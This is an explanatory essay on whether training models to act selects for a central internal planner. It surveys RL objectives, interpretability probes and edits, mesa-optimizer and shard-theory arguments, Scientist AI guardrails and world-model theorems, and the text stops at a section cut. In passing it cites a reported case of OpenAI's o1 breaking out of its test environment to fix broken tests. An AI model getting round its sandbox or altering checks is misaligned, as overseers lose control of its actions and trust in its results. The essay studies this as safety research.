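# Does the ability to act select for centralized planning inside trained models?

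## What it means for a trained model to act, to plan and to plan centrally

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts step by step to improve a score. The score can reward accurate prediction of recorded data, as when a language model learns to guess the next word of a text, or the results of the network's own actions, as when a game-playing program learns from its wins and losses. Some researchers expect that a model that learns by acting, with tools, memory and some control over its surroundings, will tend to develop one integrated system that represents goals and plans how to achieve them, while a model that learns only to predict will not. This claim conflates acting, planning and planning centrally, since a model can act without planning and can plan without a single system that does all the planning.

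### One network, two objectives

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a nearly controlled comparison between training on human moves and training by reward. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. For each position, the network assigned a probability to every legal move, and training raised the probability of the move the human expert had played. On positions outside the training set, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then copied the trained network, including its weights, and trained the copy by reward. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game.

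The reward-trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the network it came from. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. Changing the objective greatly improved play, but we can't tell from win rates whether the copy gained some ability to look ahead or simply a better set of habits.

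The update rules themselves look almost alike. With σ for the weights of the predicting network and ρ for those of the reward-trained one, they are

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}, \qquad \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t .$$

Each rule changes the probability of a move *a* in a position *s*. The prediction rule always raises the probability of a move from a human game. The reward rule uses a move the network itself played, and raises its probability if the outcome $z_t$ is +1 or lowers it if the outcome is −1.

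The predicting network is an example of a passive predictor: a model trained on recorded data, whose outputs during training do not affect what it sees next. The usual objective for such a model is to minimize the log loss on each item $x_t$ of the recording, given everything before it:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Reinforcement learning (RL) maximizes the expected sum of rewards:

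$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that results when the model acts. The expectation is over trajectories the model itself produces, so changing the weights also changes the data.

This contrast has limits. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that log loss is a special case of the policy gradient, the standard RL update. The paper treats the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word) as a complete episode. The model receives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ if it picks the recorded token, and zero otherwise. When the update is averaged over the model's choices, the probability of picking that token cancels against the size of the reward. This leaves $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$, which is exactly the gradient that lowers log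 loss.

What separates acting from predicting, then, is the length of the episode and the origin of the next state. In the full policy gradient, each action's log-probability carries a weight $G_t$, the sum of all rewards from that step onward, so a sacrifice on move 40 can earn credit for a win on move 200. In a one-step episode there is no later reward to earn. Whatever the predictor puts out, the next stretch of text comes from the recording. (A transformer's loss on later tokens does shape how it processes earlier ones, so a predictor can still profit from anticipating the text. It cannot profit from steering it.)

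The RL objective also has no term for planning or for knowledge of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the policy gradient for language models by factoring the probability of a trajectory into the model's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the model's weights, so the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient. An agent may still develop a world model, meaning internal information from which it can predict the consequences of actions, because having one raises its score, but the update does not supply one directly.

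The objectives can also conflict. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes DeepMind's comparison of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, with a similar network trained on expert games. After about 20 hours of training, the reward-trained network was stronger, but it was worse at predicting the experts' moves throughout training. In the original AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues found that the network trained to predict human moves guided the program's search better than the stronger reward-trained network, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

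Imitation falls between the two objectives. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot and a mug, where a model can learn to predict what the camera will record next, to match an expert's movement, or to improve its movements based on their results. Matching an expert produces a model that acts, but the training itself is passive prediction of a record that happens to contain actions. The same is true of much agentic fine-tuning, the further training of language models on multi-step tasks with tools, where the model often begins by copying recorded runs. According to *MATCH* (2026), such copying generalizes poorly to unfamiliar tools, which is one reason developers add RL on the results of the tool calls. *ToolVision* (2026) cautions that RL could in principle discover new behaviour, but in practice it mostly refines behaviour that imitation has already introduced.

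### How gradient descent selects structure

Selection here means the tendency of a training process to favour internal structures that improve the score. Each step of gradient descent nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the score on the latest batch of examples, so circuits that contribute grow stronger. If a planner and a set of habits would score equally well, the objective doesn't favour either, and other factors determine which one develops.

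Experiments on small transformers give some idea of what else affects which solution a network learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks learned to continue sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. When the training sequences came from few distinct sources, the network memorized those sources, even though a general method for inferring any new source from its output was available. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models this choice as a tradeoff between loss and complexity, with some success, although its measure of complexity missed a bias towards memorizing in some settings. Timing also matters. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common progression from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. In *Critical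 Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) found that the size of the initial weights and the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) could tip a transformer towards reasoning or memorizing, but only within a narrow window of training, and not on every task.

These were small prediction problems, so applying the lesson to agents is speculative. Still, the natural reading is that habits are easier to learn than planning. If so, training would probably produce planning only where habits miss much of the available reward and tasks vary too much for memorized responses to work. Acting would then select for planning only under those conditions, if at all.

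### Tools during training and tools afterwards

An action affordance is anything that lets a model's output change its surroundings or its own later inputs, such as a tool, a lasting memory or control of a computer. When a model gets an affordance matters a great deal for questions about its internal structure. If the model has it during training, the training score depends on how the model uses it, so training can favour structure that uses it well. If a developer adds it after training through a scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act), the weights don't change, and the model can only use the structure it already has.

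Training with tools may already move a good deal of ability into a model's weights. *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, access to specialist programs that locate and outline objects and estimate depth and pose. On MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning, the untrained tools setup raised the model's score by 18 points, from 29.3% to 47.2%, with no change to its weights. After training, the model scored 84.6% with the tools and 73.8% without them, so it kept much of the gain when the tools were removed. RL with tools was not the only cause. Much of the 73.8% came from a separate supervised stage, in which the team rewrote successful tool-using runs as explanations in words and trained the model to produce them without tools. Tools can also hurt a model that has not trained with them. On another test, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from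 56.4% to 49.5% when given the same tools.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two contributions in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They used RL to train two vision-language models with a tool for cropping and enlarging parts of an image, then tested each saved checkpoint with and without the tool. The total gain with the tool equals the gain without it plus the change in the gap between the two conditions. Across six benchmarks, most of the improvement was gain that also appeared without the tool. The models mainly learned to avoid being harmed by the tool. They made fewer errors after calling it and were less disturbed by the mere presence of its description, but they made little progress in using it to answer questions they would otherwise have failed. Having a tool available throughout training can therefore select for little that is specific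 to using it.

Their comparison tests the same weights in two ways, but it does not include a model trained without the tool. RL on the same questions without the tool might have produced the same improvement. To show that an affordance selected for a structure, one needs to compare models trained with and without that affordance.

Scaffolds complicate this further because they can do the planning themselves. Software that prompts a model for five options, has it score each one and then carries out the best can reasonably be called a planner, even though the model's weights may not contain one.

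### What counts as planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as planning when it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them in what it does. The definition covers planning at the moment of decision, but not the use of a simulated environment during training to improve habits that later run on their own. It allows the agent to predict consequences by any means, whereas definitions in RL research commonly require it to consult an explicit world model that its designers built in as a separate part.

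Planning depends mainly on evaluating the consequences of alternative actions. A commuter who makes the same nine turns every morning carries out a long sequence of actions, and may even be able to recite it, without considering what any other route would lead to. Having a world model isn't enough for planning either, because a network can hold the information needed to predict the result of each move without ever using it to choose between moves.

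Research on language models tends to use a different definition, which came from work on rhyming. In one example, a model is given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and must write a second line that rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts improvising, where the model writes word by word and finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end, with planning, where it settles on "rabbit" early and writes a line that leads there. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turn this into two causal conditions. The model must have a representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word later, and the same representation must cause it to choose intervening words that lead up to that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might be active as early as "Texas" and might well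 cause the final word. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the second condition fails.

Neither of those conditions requires the model to compare alternatives. A network that always settled on the first rhyme it found and wrote competently towards it would meet both conditions but fail Bush and colleagues' evaluation condition. The rhyming evidence shows that a model commits to a goal and adapts its output to reach it. This demonstrates foresight, but it isn't enough to show planning as defined above.

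### What counts as central

A central planner is a single shared internal system that represents goals and plans and directs behaviour across many tasks. The alternative is a collection of separate habits or local planners, each with its own triggers and range of tasks. Planning and centralization vary independently, so there are four combinations. Game-playing programs provide a rough example of each, but because each program plays only one game, "central" can only mean central across positions in that game.

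A trained model can act through separate habits. For example, AlphaGo contains a move-picker that adds up learned weights for small patterns in the position. It takes two microseconds per move and picks the same move as the human expert 24.2% of the time, without considering any sequence of moves.

AlphaGo's 13-layer network, used without search, is a central reflex controller because it sends every position through the same layers and produces a move in a single pass. This classification is based only on the network's design. If someone found that training had built look-ahead into those layers, the network would no longer count as a reflex controller.

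The network that Bush and colleagues studied is a borderline case of a model with many local planners. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and it represents its plans square by square, extending several routes at once. But the routes usually combine into one solution for the whole board.

The complete AlphaGo program is a central planner because it runs every decision through one search tree. It simulates continuations, favouring moves that have scored well so far or moves that its network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. It evaluates the resulting positions and plays the move it visited most often. It meets all three conditions for planning because engineers built them into the program.

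Nobody designs a trained network's internal mechanisms by hand, and evidence that the network plans is easily mistaken for evidence that its planning is centralized, or the reverse. Proof that a language model plans its rhymes does not establish whether the same machinery plans its computer code. A representation that steers behaviour in fifty different tasks might belong to a central controller that reacts to its current input without planning ahead.

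### How researchers look for these things

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. If the input determines the best plan, a capable enough probe could compute that plan itself from any activity that preserves the input. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes small (the smallest had 160 parameters) and by training matching probes on the raw puzzle board. Only the amount by which the network's probes outperform these input-only probes counts as evidence of something the network computed.

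Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took other precautions when they decoded the next ten moves of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating a grid described in text. Their decoder had to output all ten moves at once, so it could not build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. They also varied the decoder's size, reasoning that larger decoders should do consistently better if the decoder itself were solving the maze. Larger decoders did not do consistently better. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from the model's activity after reasoning, against 25% for random guessing. It predicted all five of the first moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activity before reasoning, against about 0.1%. Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because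 the model could see the entire grid and a decoder given only the grid would presumably have beaten chance too.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model has no plan, because a probe can detect only the kind of representation the researcher thought to test for. In the Sokoban network, probes for the action *n* steps ahead barely beat the baseline, while probes for plans encoded by square succeeded easily.

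Activation edits test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read. The researcher changes the network's internal activity, often by pasting in activity recorded on a different input, and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran both tests on the same rhyming task. In large models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, before the second line had begun. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect. Because a network may not use a plan that a probe can read, probes alone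 can't establish that it plans.

Edits can also miss a plan, so a failed edit is weak evidence against one. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent had been moved. The model's choices changed only when they edited all layers together, and only at certain positions in the text. Editing a single layer at the positions where their probes had worked had no effect. The model may not have used the maps that the probes decoded, or it may have stored the information in several places and relied on the unedited copies. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

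A successful edit can also mislead, because a large enough edit will change almost any network's output. Bush and colleagues therefore compared their edits with random ones of similar size. A model about to write "accountant" needs "an" before it, and Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, through similarity alone, rather than through an intermediate step that works out the article. When they amplified that feature while freezing the others, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that intermediate steps mattered.

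One behavioural test for planning is to give an agent extra time to compute before it acts. If the agent plans by search, the extra computation should improve its choices, whereas a pure habit would not benefit. The Sokoban agent gets this time as five steps at the start of a puzzle, during which it must stand still while its internal computation continues. If it then performs better, the network is using the computation, but not necessarily for search, since information may simply need several rounds to spread across a large board. The evidence for planning is much stronger if a probe can also follow the plan during the pause and the plan improves. Language models usually get extra time by writing out their reasoning, which makes the test harder to interpret because the text they write becomes new input.

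All of these tests concern planning, whereas centralization depends on whether one representation serves many tasks. The best evidence for it would be an edit developed on one task that changes behaviour appropriately on others. One candidate for such a shared system is the J-space, a small set of representations inside language models, each tied to a word the model is disposed to output. But two tasks can share a representation without sharing a planner. The "accountant" feature that Hanna and Ameisen found seems to represent the word wherever it comes up, even when the model isn't planning, so two tasks that both activate it may have only that word in common. For a planner to be central, the same machinery would have to compare courses of action in both tasks, and damaging it should impair planning in both.

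## Arguments that acting favours a central planner, and arguments that it does not

Most of these arguments predate the evidence about real networks and began as a dispute about safety. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI developers could build tools instead of autonomous agents. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. As the example shows, a system can plan without being able to act. It remained unclear whether a system that learns by acting would gain something a tool lacks, and whether that would be a central planner.

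### Choosing what to learn and how long to think

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, answered Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Performance on hard problems depends on choices, such as which data to learn from, which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult.
2. A system that learns from the results of these choices will make them better than a system whose designers fixed them in advance.
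3. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so it does no worse than a tool where other actions are useless.
4. Therefore the best agents will be at least as intelligent as the best tools, and probably more so.

In one toy problem that Gwern cites, letting a program choose its examples cuts the number it needs to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). For example, a program looking for the cut-off between two categories on a line can get within 1% after about seven tests if it always tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, whereas it would need about a hundred random examples. Robots gain even more from acting. A recording of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a model trained only on it could hardly learn to grip. A robot that tries its best guess and adjusts can gradually improve. Gwern concedes that an agent needs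 enough data to learn when not to act, and that training one can take much more computation.

This is a good case for acting, but very little of it requires a planner. "Test the midpoint" is a fixed rule that involves no comparison of possible futures. Gwern also counts attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input, as an internal action, but language models learn attention through ordinary prediction training. Under that broad definition, passive predictors already act, so acting no longer distinguishes the two kinds of training. Separate programs outside the network usually make other choices on Gwern's list, such as a network's size or learning rate.

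Gwern's economic argument has held up well. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, so firms have a strong reason to remove the human. But this doesn't give them a reason to prefer a central planner inside the model, because customers pay for results regardless of the mechanism that produces them.

Eric Drexler argued for a different route to general competence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His premises are that useful work divides into tasks of limited scope and duration, and that developers can build a separate AI service for each one, including the task of developing new services. If so, a collection of services could do everything we would want from a general agent, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

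One difficulty is that something has to decide which services to call and in what order, and it might be a central planner. Developers have also moved towards training one general model on many tasks. Drexler's argument concerns the division of labour between systems, so applying it to the inside of a single network is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one, because a network could contain many bounded routines behind one interface. Drexler did not dismiss the risks of agents, either. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of those concerns is "assumed, not debated".

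### Why training might build a general search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that itself runs a search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. If a trained network does search in this way, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Their main argument is about where the searching happens:

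1. Good performance requires a certain amount of optimization, which either the training process does in advance or the network does when it meets a task.
2. The training process has to spread its effort over every task, while the network can devote all of its own effort to the task in front of it.
3. Therefore, as tasks become more varied, training increasingly favours networks that search for themselves.

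They express this as a toy model. Suppose there are *N* tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. The training process has *P* bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It costs $f(x)$ of those bits to build a network that can do *x* bits of search on each task, and the rest goes into tuning the network's responses. The best amount of search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

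Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$, so the best network adds search until one more bit per task would use $N$ units of the budget, where $N$ is the number of tasks. As an invented example, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 tasks, the best network gets 5 bits per task from search and nearly 1,000 from stored tuning. With 100 tasks, it gets 50 from search and 75 from tuning. With 1,000 tasks, the whole budget goes into search, which supplies 100 bits per task, whereas tuning alone would supply 10.

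This model favours centralization because Hubinger and colleagues assume that the cost of building a search is roughly independent of *N*, since a general search algorithm looks much the same whatever the task. If each task instead needs its own search routine, the total cost becomes $N f(x)$, and the quantity to maximize becomes $P/N - f(x) + x$. This peaks where $f'(x) = 1$, however many tasks there are. With the same invented numbers, the network would do half a bit of search per task whether it faced ten tasks or a thousand. Task variety therefore favours a general planner only to the extent that the machinery for planning one task can be reused for others, which is disputed.

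Limited capacity may also favour search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space to store, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. Since training tends to favour simple solutions, Hubinger and colleagues think it could produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze. They also describe pressures against search. Search takes time to run, so a limit on computation favours stored responses. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

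This reasoning also applies to models that only predict, since internet text is extremely varied and a language model has limited capacity too. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people may require mechanisms for weighing options, which a network could then reuse to weigh its own. If they are right, prediction could also select for planning, and agents and predictors would differ only in degree.

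Shard theory starts from what reward does to a network during training. Quintin Pope and a collaborator proposed it in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), mainly to explain how people come to want things. They assume that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations depend on the situation. A toddler who gets juice after reaching for a cup becomes more likely to reach for a cup when one is in view, without acquiring a general goal of maximizing reward. They conclude that reward builds many drives ("shards"), each active in the contexts that shaped it.

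The theory is a serious challenge to the idea of a single goal, but a weaker one to the idea of a single planner. Drives can share a world model and compete to influence the same planning process, much as a person who wants both juice and sleep uses one brain to work out how to get them. When drives conflict, a network that resolves the conflict well should earn more reward than one that acts indecisively. "Central" can therefore refer to shared machinery for making plans or to a shared set of goals for the plans to serve, and a network could have one without the other.

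### Learning from people and learning from consequences

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, contrasts two sources of ability in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence:

1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences cannot be choosing actions at random, so there must be some explanation of how it finds ones that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
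3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know.
4. Therefore an AI that goes far beyond human knowledge must draw on consequentialism.

Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation during prediction training. On this view, either language models will remain imitators and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or someone will modify them to rely on consequentialism. Byrnes expects the first outcome.

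A commenter on the essay objected that good enough imitation of people would include imitation of how they invent things, perhaps along with their social instincts. Byrnes replied that a model can learn to imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics without learning the process that changed them. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years. For their science to keep advancing, something in the box would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that it would have to judge ideas by their consequences. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to defend a strict limit on what they can do. But these results don't establish whether imitation or reinforcement learning was responsible, because developers use both to train these models.

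Even if Byrnes is right about consequences, the search need not happen inside the trained network. Byrnes's category includes RL as well as planning algorithms, and in RL the search may happen during training and leave the network with only fast habits. Likewise, a program that updates the models' weights could select the ideas in the sealed box.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes a language model trained only to predict from the characters it produces. Such training favours accuracy and gives the model no reason to prefer one state of the world over another. But accurately predicting text by and about people requires some representation of their goals and plans. Janus concludes that a predictor with no goals of its own can produce characters who plan, much as the laws of physics govern a chess player without favouring either side. Gwern had thought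 the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, proved good at playing the part of agents. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar replied to janus that predictors may become more like agents once their outputs affect their later inputs.

On the simulator view, a model could still have a planner that is central in one respect, since it may well use the same machinery to plan for a detective in one story and a thief in another. But it would not have goals that persist when the character changes.

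### Why coherent behaviour is not enough

Some writers have tried to derive goals from rationality itself, without any reference to training. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reconstructs their argument:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability), the agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse than others available to it.
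2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies.
3. Therefore we can represent sufficiently advanced agents as maximizing expected utility, and they are likely to seem goal-directed.

The essay denies that any theorem establishes the opening premise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already made a simpler objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any agent, one can define a utility function $U(h, a)$ that equals 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Every agent, even a robot that only twitches, perfectly maximizes the function defined this way for it, so the fact that an agent maximizes some utility function rules out no behaviour and implies nothing about goals. Shah's objection would not apply to a system that explicitly represents and maximizes a utility function. Such a function would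 have to be fairly simple, and Shah expects that maximizing it would usually lead to goal-directed behaviour.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes agents towards consistently favouring certain outcomes, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will. RL can supply such a push, since a robot that only twitches would score badly on almost any useful task. But the push is on behaviour, and a large enough collection of habits can produce behaviour as consistent as a planner's.

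Anecdotes about determined AI systems have the same weakness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests as a sign that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. The episode is good evidence that the model could get around an obstacle, but little evidence that one internal system handles every kind of obstacle.

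### Scientist AI, a bet on prediction without agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system whose safety depends on which side of this dispute is right. The system, called "Scientist AI", would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would explain what people say and do instead of imitating them. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

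The proposal assumes that a system can understand agents without becoming one, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may itself produce a reusable optimizer. It also assumes that developers can keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. A published election forecast can change the result, for example, so a predictor might gain accuracy by making its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Finally, they assume that the training objective has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the system closer to it.

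In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio added that agentic predictors are an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This argument would hold if training picked among accurate predictors more or less at random. But if internal search improves prediction, gradient descent could find it despite its rarity, just as it finds accurate predictors among a vast number of useless networks.

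LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, blames much unintended agency on assistant training. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, training a model to please people makes it sensitive to the consequences of its own outputs, whereas developers would never train the Scientist AI's predictor to act. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical framework for the proposal, which the 2025 paper had made without equations. The new paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and 15 co-authors, offers guarantees against agency arising within the predictor. These guarantees do not prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

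*Tools want to become agents* objects that a capable tool, when asked for the best plan, may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, since it could be the most effective resource the owner has. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent, and doubts that a system could predict the world without modelling itself. Gwern's argument implies that such a system would also be less capable than its rivals. Bengio and colleagues disagree, because they think probabilistic predictions can identify the most informative experiments without any RL. Gwern would presumably count choosing experiments as acting, so they disagree partly about what "acting" means.

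### What each side should expect to find

These positions imply different results when researchers examine a network's internals. The table compares the claim that acting selects for a central planner with the claim that it produces many local mechanisms. The second claim is closer to Drexler's services and to shard theory.

| Test | Acting selects for a central planner | Acting builds many local mechanisms |
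|---|---|---|
| Train matched models with and without action affordances | The models trained to act do more planning, through shared machinery | The models trained to act have better habits and more specialized routines |
| Damage the planning machinery found on one task | Planning gets worse on unrelated tasks | Planning on unrelated tasks is mostly intact |
| Edit the representation of a goal | Plans change to suit the new goal in many settings | Plans change only in settings like those where the goal developed |
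| Add more varied tasks to training | Existing routines merge or give way to a general one | New routines accumulate beside the old ones |

If janus is right, base models should already plan, and the goals they plan toward should change with the character the prompt calls for. Further training might then make one character more dominant without building a new planner. Finding planning in a base model would show that planning doesn't require acting, but acting could still make planning more centralized.

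Results could also be mixed. Damage to one search routine might impair planning everywhere, while edits to goals might work only in particular contexts. The network would then have shared planning machinery without a shared set of goals. That would support Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that search is reusable, and it would be equally consistent with shard theory.

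## What success at long tasks proves about an agent's internal model

To plan, an agent must be able to predict the results of its actions. If acting selects for planners, it should therefore also select for world models. Researchers have proved theorems about this part of the argument. Under each theorem, any agent that does well enough on a certain set of tasks must contain certain information about its environment, regardless of its architecture or training.

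### The Good Regulator Theorem

The oldest of these results is the Good Regulator Theorem, which the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, and the best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that the simplest of the best regulators are homomorphic images of the system. Such a regulator always does the same thing when the system is in the same state, so its actions form a simplified map of the system's states.

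The model can be so simplified that it contains no information. Suppose that keeping a window shut gives the steadiest room temperature in any weather. The simplest regulator then always keeps the window shut, and under the theorem, it qualifies as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows only that the regulator acts deterministically, which a constant policy does. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the less extreme example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, without predicting anything.

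Attempts to repair the theorem have made it more general, but the model it guarantees is no more substantial. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, showed in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an optimal regulator behaves as if it first reconstructs the system's state and then chooses its action, but it need not do this internally. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their surroundings. An outside observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as well as on the regulator.

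### Either-or goals that reveal probabilities

Keeping something steady is too easy a task to require much knowledge. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked instead at agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, each made up of several steps. They made four main assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
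2. The agent can see the full state of the environment.
3. The agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
4. On every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

A goal might be to reach the kitchen and then switch on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The proof relies on these either-or goals.

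Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. We ask the robot to pull one of two levers and then push the door 100 times. If it pulls the left lever, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it pulls the right lever, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 10, a competent robot pulls the right lever, because the door will almost certainly open more than ten times. When *r* is 50, it pulls the left one. If we repeat the question for every *r* from 0 to 100, an optimal robot switches levers at about 30. From these choices we can infer that the door opens on about 30% of pushes, without asking the robot for a probability or watching it push the door.

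An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the robot may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate. It can then choose the worse lever only if that lever's chance of success is at least a tenth of the better one's. For this door, it would still have to switch somewhere between about 24 and 36. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

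$$|\hat p-p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}},$$

where $p$ is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat p$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The error shrinks as goals get longer, even if the agent often fails. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can do well without knowing how rare they are. If an event has a probability of 0.001, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is almost five times the probability itself.

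However, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover even rough transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at one-step goals. To open a door on the next step, such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to open it. It would press the red button whether red works 90% of the time and blue 20%, or red works 2% of the time and blue 1%, so its choice shows only which probability is larger. So the length of a task matters, which the Good Regulator Theorem could not show.

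A further experiment tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the fourth assumption, so the theorem did not apply to them. The method still recovered transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

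### Regret as a limit on wrong bets

That experiment suggested that good average performance might be enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that assumes good average performance and also covers agents that choose their actions partly at random. Nayebi calls the results "selection theorems", but they concern what a successful agent must contain, not how likely training is to produce one.

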